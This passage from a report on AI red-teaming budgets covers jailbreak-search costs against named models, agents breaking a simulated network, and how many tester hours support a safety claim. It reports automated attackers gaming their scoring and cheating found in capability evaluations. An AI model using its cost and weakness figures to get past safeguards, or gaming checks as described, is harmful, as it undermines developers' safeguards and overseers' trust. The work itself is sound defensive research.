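A scenario counts toward the 100% if any participant broke it. Up to about 500 people tried each scenario, while the search had a single run. The crowd also made many attempts. In one challenge, about 0.2% of submissions succeeded, which implies at least 400 submissions.

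Nasr and colleagues say that the search's results varied a lot between runs, so more runs would probably have helped. Three runs would break 97% of the scenarios if each run had an independent 69% chance of breaking each one, but no number of runs would break more than 69% if the search could never break the remaining 31%.

Comparing the search with individuals is fairer, and the gap between it and the best person was only about two scenarios. But only three people tried every scenario, and they didn't spend equal effort on each. The search also had some advantages, including access to the filter's confidence score when a defence filtered suspicious text, while participants didn't know which defences they faced or whether there were any.

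The search used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, to write its attacks, so the 69% is out of date as a measure of what automated attackers can do. Later ones have had more success against agents, as in Gray Swan's test of the Beam model, and can now break into whole simulated networks. But a large automated search in 2026 found nothing that worked against the best-defended chatbots.

### The price of a universal jailbreak

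FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, carried out that search in July 2026 (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). The researchers collected 67 known jailbreak techniques, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways, and tested 1,000 random combinations on each model. One experienced red-teamer then chose another 500 combinations from the same techniques. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five domains, such as chemical weapons or hacking.

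| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random combinations | From 500 expert choices | Average cost of one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The raw counts understate the benefit of expertise because the expert chose only half as many combinations. The share of combinations that worked rose from 6.3% to 77% on Grok 4.5, a factor of 12, and from 1.8% to 46% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, a factor of 26.

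Random search and the expert did best on the same models and domains (correlation 0.93). Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert improved attacks on known weak points and didn't find new ones. But the expert could use only the 67 techniques and had to spread the choices evenly across the main strategies. Those rules left little room to invent a new kind of attack, so the result is weak evidence about whether experts can. On the two strongest models, where the existing techniques didn't work, better combinations of them didn't help either.

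The $58 is the total cost of testing random combinations on Grok 4.5, divided by the 63 jailbreaks found. An attacker who needs only one jailbreak can't count on finding it for that average cost. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated the cost of trying combinations one at a time and confirming that one works reliably, adjusting for the fact that many of the successes are near-copies. On this stricter measure, a jailbreak for Grok 4.5 costs an estimated $102 to $206, depending on the domain. The estimate for hacking is $206, compared with the $24 in FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

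The announcement also describes the $58 attack as working in every domain tested, but the technical report found no universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5.

Both estimates assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit, so they leave out the work of collecting the techniques and building the software. They also leave out any accounts the attacker loses to bans and the cost of checking whether the model's answers are correct. The test excluded attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which cost more but can be particularly effective against strong safeguards.

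The $14,000 figure for the strongest models is a statistical lower bound on the cost of this kind of search. None of the 1,000 random combinations worked, so the true share that work is probably below 0.3%. A model that could withstand a million dollars' worth of random search would have received the same figure. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same lower bound for biology, where neither had a universal jailbreak.

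### Contests and company networks

AI agents have also moved up the rankings in security contests. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025) report how their company's agent did in five CTFs that year.

| Contest | Teams | Hours active | Flags or challenges solved | Best rank | Final rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI vs Humans | 163 | 3 | 19 of 20 | 6 | 21 |
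| Cyber Apocalypse | 8,129 | 3 | 30 of 77 | 22 | 859 |
| Dragos OT | over 1,200 | 24 | 32 of 34 | 1 | 6 |
| Pointer Overflow | 635 | 24 | 58 | 14 | 21 |
| Neurogrid | 155, all AI | 48 | 41 of 45 | 1 | 1 |

The developers argue that agents have "solved" this style of contest, and that their agent lost places mainly because they switched it off early. This is convincing for the two contests in which it ran for only three hours. In the Dragos industrial control systems contest, the agent was the first to reach 10,000 points, about ten minutes ahead of the fastest human team. But it scored its last points after about 20 hours, nearly four hours before the developers stopped it, and human teams kept scoring until the end. On this evidence, the 2025 agent saved people time on challenges they would have solved anyway, and left them the hardest ones.

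By late 2026, agents could do much more. The AI Security Institute (AISI) built its hardest test so far, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Unlike a CTF challenge, the network had no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, Constantin reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

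| OpenAI model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | all 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the AI Security Institute (AISI), reports 12 successes in 12 runs, which implies a true success rate of at least 78% at 95% confidence. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen in its simulated networks before. In April, the best model had only just managed a small, weakly defended network.

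The test conditions favoured the attacker. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. A criminal using the public version would first have to get past the safeguards, and a real company might notice an intruder within 15 hours. The $168 covers only the use of the model, but at $150 an hour it would pay for little more than an hour of an expert's time, and few experts could break into a hardened network that quickly.

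Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that neither GPT-6 Astra nor its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved any challenge in the top difficulty category, "Elite". The tests include finding unknown vulnerabilities in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones and 39% of hard ones, compared with 14% to 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because GPT-6 Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, the difficulty ratings are an imperfect guide to which work still needs a person.

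### More attempts without more ideas

When attempts take little effort, a red team can make more of them without trying anything new. Bhatt, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Large Empirical Case Study*, tested this on GPT-4o-mini, a small older model acting as an agent with access to files, email and the web. They ran up to 100 copies of an automated attacker for 60 seconds each, giving each a different random starting point.

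The first 20 attacker copies found four types of attack. The next 80 found no new types, although the number of successful attacks rose from 10 to 54. The scaling exponent for types was therefore zero between 20 and 100 copies.

The types were broad categories, such as making the agent write a file or run a command. Only a handful existed, so the count had to level off early. Finer categories might have shown more growth. The results also depended heavily on luck, since the same attacker produced anywhere from 0 to 16 alerts with different starting points.

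Using different kinds of automated attackers may help more than running more copies of one. One improved attacker found five attacks, all of the same type, while a group of three simpler attackers with different settings found two attacks, each of a different type. These numbers are tiny, but they fit the evidence from bug bounties that people with different approaches find different flaws. Copies of one program search in similar ways, so a hundred copies may add less than a second person with a different background.

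Somebody also has to decide which results matter. Making an agent write a harmless file and making it delete a customer's records may each count as one success. An automated attacker can rank them only if its designers specified what the owner cares about. Even then, it may learn to score well without doing any damage. When Bhatt and colleagues gave their attacker bonus points for behaviour that resembled a real attack, it produced 18 alerts and no real attacks.

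### Checking results

Between 70% and 90% of the alerts in Bhatt and colleagues' experiments were false. CTF players avoid this problem because the flag confirms each solution, which probably helps explain why agents did so well at CTFs so early. In most other searches, someone has to confirm each result, as curl's maintainers found when AI-written reports filled their bug bounty program.

Agents also spend most of their own time on checking. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 300 runs in which an AI agent looked for vulnerabilities in open-source software. Checking whether a suspected vulnerability was real took 11.1 times as long as forming the suspicion, and used 73.8% of the total time. In an average run, the agent suspected 32 vulnerabilities, began checking 24 of them and gave up on 63% of those checks, so it finished about nine.

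If checking takes 73.8% of the agent's time, generating new suspicions instantly would let it get through only about 36% more of them (1/0.738 = 1.36). Halving the time each check takes would let it get through 58% more. A developer who wants more finds should therefore work on faster checks first.

Zhang and colleagues used the same bottleneck as a defence. They added five decoys to each program, pieces of code that look vulnerable but are safe. In one design, the dangerous part runs only if an input satisfies an equation that has no solution. The program's owner knows there is no solution because they hold two secret prime numbers, but anyone else would have to solve a hard mathematical problem to be sure.

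With the decoys in place, five AI models found 38.7% to 60.4% fewer real vulnerabilities on the same budget. One model still found 37.2% fewer after the researchers warned it about possible decoys. The warning also made it find fewer vulnerabilities in programs without decoys, because it treated real vulnerabilities as possible decoys. Decoys would presumably slow down honest bug hunters too, so a company that relies on a bounty might lose more than it gains.

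Automated judges make checking less work, but they make mistakes. Timm and colleagues compared theirs with human judgements of 600 responses and found that it missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the other responses. The human judges also made mistakes. When they rechecked the 84 responses on which they and the automated judge had disagreed, they reversed their own verdict on 18.

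When real breaks are rare, a false-alarm rate of 2.3% can produce far more false alarms than real breaks. Suppose a program makes 100,000 attempts and one in 1,000 succeeds. The judge would flag about 76 of the 100 real breaks, along with about 2,300 failures. A person spending five minutes on each flagged attempt would need almost 200 hours to review them all. The false-alarm rate may be lower on well-defended models, since the judge made no false alarms in 100 responses from Claude Opus 4.7. Requiring a jailbreak to work on dozens of requests, as FAR.AI did, also filters out most isolated errors.

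### An expert hour compared with machine attempts

Suppose an expert costs $150 an hour and a machine attempt costs $0.10, so an expert hour costs as much as 1,500 attempts. If each attempt has an independent chance q of success, a break by machine costs $0.10/q on average. The expert is cheaper if they need fewer than 1/(1,500q) hours per break.

If the judge wrongly flags 2.3% of attempts and the expert spends five minutes checking each false alarm, checking adds about $0.29 to the average cost of an attempt. The full cost per attempt is then about $0.39, so the price of an expert hour buys only 387 attempts.

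| Machine's chance per attempt | Expert is cheaper if a break takes them less than | The same, with checking included |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 40 minutes | 2.6 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6.7 hours | 26 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 67 hours | 258 hours |

On a weak target, few experts can compete with the machine. AISI's experts have needed five to seven hours to break well-defended systems. At that speed, they would be cheaper than a machine with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success per attempt if its results needed checking, and would cost about the same if they didn't. The table assumes that attempts are independent and that the machine's chance of success stays the same. If the machine runs out of new attacks to try, its later attempts are worth less and the expert's hours are worth more.

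FAR.AI's results allow a similar calculation for an expert who guides the automated attacker instead of competing with it. Testing one random combination cost about $3.65 on average on Grok 4.5 and $5 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the expert's choices cost the same to test, guidance at $150 an hour lowers the cost per jailbreak when each choice takes the expert less than about 16 minutes on Grok 4.5, or 49 minutes on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert's choices probably cost somewhat more to test, because more of them reach the longer tests.

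For someone who needs only one jailbreak and has to hire the expert for at least an hour, the cheaper method depends on the model. On Grok 4.5, random search costs $58 on average, less than the expert's $150 fee alone. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, an hour of advice plus a few tests would cost about $160, compared with an average of $278 for random search.

An expert can add the most by finding a method the machine doesn't have. Suppose the machine succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, and each break costs about $39,000, including checking. An expert then spends 100 hours, at a cost of $15,000, on a new idea that raises the machine's success rate to one in 1,000. Each break now costs about $390, so the first one alone saves more than the $15,000 spent on the idea.

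## How large a credible red-teaming budget must be

How much testing is enough depends on what the developer wants to claim, whether it pays for experts, crowds or machines. A claim that attackers who spend A hours in total have at most a 10% chance of finding a universal jailbreak is more useful than "we tested the model thoroughly", which nobody can check. The developer can work out how many hours testers must spend without finding a universal jailbreak to support the first claim.

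### The bound from finding nothing

Suppose testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that they find none in T hours is then exp(−λT), which is about 5% when λ is 3/T. If they do find none, the 95% upper limit on the rate is 3/T, because at any higher rate they would have had more than a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Attackers who work at the same rate for A hours have a chance of 1 − exp(−λA) of finding at least one jailbreak. This stays below 10% as long as λA is below 0.105. Putting 3/T in place of λ gives:

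T = (3 / 0.105) × A, or about 28 × A

So 3,000 hours of red-teaming without a successful break cover only about 105 attacker hours, less than three weeks of full-time work by one person. By the same rule, the 1,700 hours that red-teamers spent on Constitutional Classifiers++ cover about 60 attacker hours.

The ratio of tester hours to attacker hours that a developer needs depends on how small a chance of a successful attack it wants to claim and how confident it wants to be in that claim.

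| Highest chance allowed to attackers | Ratio at 90% confidence | Ratio at 95% | Ratio at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3 | 4.3 | 6.6 |
| 10% | 22 | 28 | 44 |
| 1% | 229 | 298 | 458 |

Lowering the attackers' chance from 10% to 1% takes about ten times as many hours, while raising the confidence from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more.

If the testers find one universal jailbreak in T hours, the upper limit rises to 4.7/T, and the ratio for a 10% chance rises from 28 to 45. That limit still holds after the developer fixes the jailbreak, as long as the fix made no other attack easier. Retraining a model can make other attacks easier, so a cautious developer would restart the count of testing hours.

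The 3/T limit is deliberately pessimistic. If we start by assuming that every break rate is equally likely, then after T hours without a break, the chance of one in the next A hours is A/(A + T). Under that assumption, 3,000 hours cover 333 attacker hours instead of 105. But a sceptical outsider may not share the assumption, so the stricter 3/T limit is better for a public claim.

### Relaxing the assumptions

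The ratio of 28 assumes that testers and attackers are equally skilled, that their success rate is constant and that the target doesn't change.

If one tester hour achieves as much as s attacker hours, the requirement falls to 28 × A / s. A developer could estimate s by timing testers and attackers on an older model that both can break. If novice attackers need 50 hours on average and the testers need 5, s is 10, and 3,000 tester hours cover about 1,050 novice hours. The ratio may not hold for the new model, though, because the testers could lose their advantage if it came only from knowing old tricks that the new model blocks.

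Giving red-teamers fuller access has a similar effect to using more skilled ones, but nobody seems to have measured how large the effect is. A developer that counts fuller access in its favor therefore needs to make its own comparison.

The assumption of a constant rate is weakest for people who work at the task for a long time. Testers who each work for ten hours may still be learning when they stop, so their failures are weak evidence of what one determined attacker could do in hour 200.

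The target also changes with every update, and nobody can calculate how much the earlier hours are still worth without testing the new version.

A is the total number of hours spent by everyone who might attack. If 1,000 people each spend ten hours, A is 10,000, and the developer needs about 284,000 tester hours. The total matters because attackers can share what they find, so a single success may be enough for all of them. If every attacker worked alone and shared nothing, the developer could instead claim that each has at most a 10% chance of success, which would take only 284 tester hours, but that weaker claim would still allow about 100 of the 1,000 to succeed.

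Automation also raises A. If a tool lets attackers do ten hours' work in one, 100 hours of their time count as 1,000. The effects cancel out if testers have the same tool, but if it appears after testing has finished, the earlier hours count for only a tenth as much. In February 2026, AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Human testing done without such a technique is poor evidence of how well a system would withstand attackers who have it.

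### How other safeguards reduce the requirement

A developer can also reduce A by banning attackers' accounts. If it bans an account after half an hour of attacks on average, and an attacker needs four and a half hours to get a new one, the attacker spends only a tenth of their time attacking the model.

Monitoring and fast repair help by reducing the share of jailbreaks that last long enough to be dangerous. Suppose a jailbreak is useful only if it works for a month, and the developer detects and repairs 80% of jailbreaks before then. Only one in five is then dangerous, which has the same effect on the claim as cutting A by 80%.

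| Safeguards besides the model's own | Effective attacker hours, out of 1,000 | Tester hours needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 28,400 |
| Bans | 100 | 2,840 |
| Bans, detection and repair | 20 | 570 |

Safeguards and testing are therefore partial substitutes. At $150 an hour, the bans in this example save about $3.8 million of testing, so the developer could spend a lot on identity checks and still save money overall.

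The saving depends on the accuracy of the figures used to estimate it. A developer that assumes its monitors catch 80% of jailbreaks, when they catch 40%, will do a third of the testing it needs. The monitors need testing too, and AISI reported in November 2026 that the choice of attack policy can make evaluations of monitors misleading. The two reductions also multiply only if they are independent. An attacker skilled enough to avoid bans may be equally good at hiding a jailbreak from the monitors. Neither reduction applies to a model whose weights anyone can download.

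### A safety case built on red-team hours

A safety case is a structured argument that a system poses less than a stated level of risk in a particular setting. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, recommends five steps for evaluating safeguards against misuse:

- State what the safeguards must prevent, and by which attackers.
- List the safeguards, including those that control access and those that keep the others working over time.
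- Gather evidence that they work, with third parties producing or checking some of it.
- Plan regular reassessment, because new jailbreaks appear after release.
- Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient.

These steps don't establish how many hours of failed attacks would be enough. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) give more detail for a hypothetical developer in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. They assume that the main danger comes from novices, people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

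Experts first write a set of harmful requests that someone trying to misuse the model would make. Red-teamers then try to get the guarded model to answer them. Each answer scores between 0 and 1, where 1 means as helpful as an unguarded model's answer. For each red-teamer, the developer plots the number of requests answered against the hours spent getting past the safeguards.

Clymer and colleagues count account bans as extra time. The developer tells the red-teamers when it would have banned them and adds hours to their record, but lets them continue because a real ban would interrupt the search. A separate team measures how long it takes to get around the identity checks.

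The developer combines the curves and feeds them into what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model, which estimates how much risk the AI model adds. The yearly risk is:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts a year, D is the average damage from a successful one, f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to work, and p(t) is the chance of success after t hours. The developer estimates R without the AI model and again with the guarded model. The difference is the uplift.

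Red-team results enter through p(t). Suppose an attacker with an unguarded model makes Q requests an hour, and getting r requests past the safeguards takes E(r) extra hours. Then:

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

In words, the attacker makes the same progress but takes longer. Attackers who aren't willing to work that long give up before they succeed.

To use invented numbers, suppose ten people a year each spend 600 hours on an attempt. With an unguarded model, they make one request an hour, and each 100 hours of work adds one percentage point to their chance of success. Without any AI model, they have a 1% chance of success after 600 hours.

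| Situation | Hours left for the attempt itself | Chance of success | Successes a year | Added by the AI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 600 | 1% | 0.1 | – |
| Unguarded model | 600 | 6% | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Two hours of evasion for every request | 200 | 2% | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 100 hours to find a universal jailbreak, then none | 500 | 5% | 0.5 | 0.4 |

An attacker who spends a hundred hours finding a universal jailbreak can then reuse it for every request. A defence that takes two hours to break for each request removes far more of the risk, because the attacker's work grows with the number of requests.

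Under the safety case, red-teamers keep working after release, sometimes for months, and can search the internet for jailbreaks or buy them on black markets, as an attacker could. If the estimated risk is heading above the threshold, the developer has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues chose the one-month limit arbitrarily, then checked it with a simulation in which a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats all the safeguards. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, because novices need time to complete an attempt.

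### The weakest steps in the safety case

The procedure works best when red-teamers succeed sometimes. If they never get an answer, the curve is flat at zero and has no trend to extrapolate. The developer must then use an upper limit such as 3/T, which can still allow for a lot of risk unless T is very large.

Clymer and colleagues require red-teamers to be more competent on average than novice attackers. But a group of 1,000 novices may include several who are very good at jailbreaking, and the others can copy them. Letting red-teamers search for jailbreaks already in circulation covers attacks that somebody has posted or offered for sale, but not those that a small group keeps to itself.

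The uplift model also treats each attempt as independent, but when attackers share a jailbreak, one person's success raises everyone else's chances at once. The simulation of a sudden universal jailbreak handles this better than the main formula, although it assumes that news of the jailbreak doesn't encourage more people to try.

A month is too long for harms that happen quickly. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15 hours to break into AISI's hardest simulated network, so a hacker with a jailbreak might finish before the developer noticed. Clymer and colleagues leave fast-moving harms as an open question, and say this kind of case is also hard to make when a few requests can do significant harm.

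Several inputs are expert judgements. In the invented example, 100 attempts a year instead of ten would raise the added risk tenfold, and there is little data on the true number. Other inputs come from tests of the unguarded model's abilities, and these tests can also be misleading. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

Clymer and colleagues describe the uplift model as a toy with highly uncertain parameters. A developer can allow for this uncertainty by choosing pessimistic values throughout, but Clymer and colleagues warn that too much pessimism would raise false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the safety case as one of several possible routes. A developer might instead argue that its model isn't capable enough to be dangerous, or work on making society more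 resilient.

Even with these weaknesses, the method is better than reporting only the number of hours, because critics can see which assumption they disagree with and change it.

### What the hours cost

The table shows the cost of meeting the basic requirement (a 10% chance, 95% confidence and equal skill) at hourly rates of $50 for general testers and $150 for experts.

| Attacker hours to cover | Tester hours | Cost at $50 an hour | Cost at $150 an hour |
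|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 284 | $14,000 | $43,000 |
| 100 | 2,840 | $142,000 | $426,000 |
| 1,000 | 28,400 | $1.4 million | $4.3 million |
| 10,000 | 284,000 | $14 million | $43 million |

If experts are more than three times as productive as general testers, they are cheaper despite their higher wage. The table leaves out the costs of computing, grading and management.

At $150 an hour, the largest known prize pool for a jailbreak contest, $300,000, would pay for 2,000 expert hours, enough to cover about 70 attacker hours. Anthropic's private test of its classifiers paid $95,000 for about 4,720 hours, which would have cost $708,000 at that rate. Prizes buy hours cheaply, but those hours are hard to use as support for a claim. If a bounty pays only for universal jailbreaks and nobody finds one, the owner can't tell whether 500 people tried hard or whether most gave up after an hour because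 the odds looked poor. Paying by the hour and recording the time works better for the hours that support the claim. Clymer and colleagues recommend paying contractors a flat wage plus a bonus for success, and dropping those who do much worse than the rest. They also say that red-teamers shouldn't own shares in the developer, since a shareholder gains if the model passes.

Companies' spending on experts is harder to compare, because the organisations in Feffer and colleagues' 2024 review usually disclosed such costs only for crowdsourced testers.

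### Outside assessors in late 2026

Two recent programs give outsiders much deeper access than a contest does. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would get employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people and gets company equipment and workspace. According to Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic can't veto the team's conclusions but can require some redactions.

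A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as organisations that would work inside the company. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working for four months. If all six work full time, that is about 3,800 person-hours, or $570,000 at $150 an hour.

By the basic rule, 3,800 hours without a break would cover about 135 attacker hours. But Apollo Research is investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them, not whether outsiders can jailbreak them, so its hours can't support a claim about misuse. METR's first OpenAI assessment looks for misaligned behaviour in one large training run, according to the company's announcement, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Adding up the hours from all these programs would give a large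 total that doesn't support any single claim.

The terms of access also affect how much an hour of work is worth. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot by Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, due to start in early December. Transluce's staff accept no payment, and OpenAI covers computing costs. The staff can see the models' raw reasoning and selected internal evaluations. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce says this is not comparable to "employee-like" access.

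OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-like access in September. Critics told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list. Talking to staff affects the budget because an employee can point out in minutes a weak spot that an outsider might spend weeks looking for.

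External assessors have more freedom to publish than they used to. Contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) required assessors to get written approval before publishing. Transluce now has editorial control over its report, although OpenAI can request redactions and results on internal-only models must stay private. According to the 2025 post, OpenAI also offers to pay all its assessors and never ties payment to the results. This removes one source of bias, but an assessor who hopes for further work may still prefer not to upset the client.

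Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors try to verify or falsify developers' specific safety claims, and warns that under-resourced assessments "may not amount to much". If developers published those claims before the assessment, it would be much easier to judge whether the resources were adequate. Regulation offers limited help so far. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI says developers should give outside evaluators appropriate access, but doesn't specify what access is appropriate.

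### Dividing the hours between depth and breadth

A budget of 3,000 hours could be split between 100 people working 30 hours each or ten people working 300 hours each. The better split depends on how a person's chance of success changes as they keep working. For tests in which nobody found a break, the table shows how long one attacker could work before their chance of success might exceed 10%.

| One person's hourly chance of success | 100 people for 30 hours | 10 people for 300 hours | 50 people for 30 hours and 5 for 300 |
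|---|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | 105 hours | 105 hours | 105 hours |
| Rises in proportion to hours worked | 56 hours | 178 hours | 132 hours |
| Falls in proportion to the square root of hours worked | 371 hours | 37 hours | 161 hours |

The calculation adds up each tester's accumulated chance of success, which grows in proportion to hours worked, their square, or their square root. The testers' total must be 28 times the attacker's.

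A few long campaigns give the best evidence about a persistent attacker if people get better as they learn the system, but many short campaigns are better if people use their best ideas early. Nobody knows in advance which is true of a new safeguard, and the mixed plan never does worse than the 105 hours of the constant case. The 371-hour figure needs some caution because it extrapolates far beyond the 30 hours that anyone worked.

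Another reason to include many people is that a small group may happen to contain nobody who can succeed, and more hours from the same people wouldn't fix that. If a quarter of people with similar backgrounds could succeed, the chance of picking ten who can't is still about 6%. If 100 testers all fail, that rules out the share who could succeed being above about 3%.

Breadth also means variety in methods. Feffer and colleagues (2026) note that rewriting the instructions costs very little, so a manager could give different groups different instructions before paying for more hours.

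The developer should keep some of the money in reserve. If testers find a serious flaw in the last week, the developer will need to repair it and test the new version. With no money left, it will be tempted to rely on testing done before the repair.

### When to stop

Before testing begins, the developer should set the number of hours its claim requires. If it stops whenever the results look good, the 95% confidence no longer holds. Suppose a model's true rate is 3/T, so that a campaign of T hours has a 5% chance of finding nothing. If a developer ran ten such campaigns and its repairs between them had no effect, it would still have a 40% chance of at least one clean result, which would look like good evidence if published alone.

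According to the same study by Feffer and colleagues, some exercises instead stop when the results converge. The rate of new findings is a sensible guide to whether more searching is worth the money. If testers cost $150 an hour and find a new flaw every 40 hours, each flaw costs $6,000. Once they find one only every 400 hours, each one costs $60,000, and the developer may do better to spend the money on a stronger safeguard.

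The manager should stop only when newcomers with different methods have also stopped finding much, which the Good–Turing estimate can help to judge.

Showing that the discovery rate is low may take more testing than managers expect. To show with 95% confidence that it is below one new flaw per 100 hours, testers need to go 300 hours without finding one. One tester completes only about 40 of those hours in a week.

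Before release, a developer should stop testing only when testers have worked the planned minimum hours and are finding few new flaws. A low discovery rate isn't enough by itself, because testers may have run out of minor flaws while one rare universal jailbreak remains. After release, the developer still needs some testing for as long as attackers keep trying.

### What to publish

An outsider can't check a red-teaming claim from the total hours alone. Feffer and colleagues' 2024 review includes questions about the version tested, the team's makeup, incentives and access, and the time, computing and money the team used. In their 2026 study, they add the team's instructions and argue that nobody can interpret the results without them.

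For a claim about attacker hours, the most useful items are these:

| Item | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|
| The exact claim and the standard for a break | Check that the test measured the right thing |
| Hours for each tester, and how the developer measured them | Separate long campaigns from short visits |
| Skill, pay and access | Judge how many attacker hours a tester hour is worth |
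| Model version and active safeguards | See whether the result applies to the product on sale |
| The time of every break and repair | Recalculate the upper limit and see which hours still count |
| Number of testers who found each flaw | Estimate what remains unfound |
| Every campaign, including failed ones | Spot a clean result picked from many |

The safeguards often differ between versions of the same product. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, recommends reporting separately on each major way that customers can reach a model. It also recommends reporting how often the safeguards block harmless requests, since a model that refuses everything would pass any jailbreak test. According to the report, current evaluations mostly cover the model's own safeguards and leave out access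 controls and monitoring. These measures could reduce A the most, but developers that rely on them have the least public evidence that their safeguards work.

Developers have good reasons not to disclose working jailbreaks, and some delay before publication gives them time to fix the problems. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix findings before publication. The published report should then give results from before and after the fix.

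Redactions can remove most of the evidence a reader needs. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR then published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Transluce plans to list what access it requested and what OpenAI declined, and to document its working conditions under a shared standard called AEF-1. A red team could similarly withhold the text of every jailbreak but publish how many hours each person worked and when each break occurred, which would be enough to recalculate the bound.
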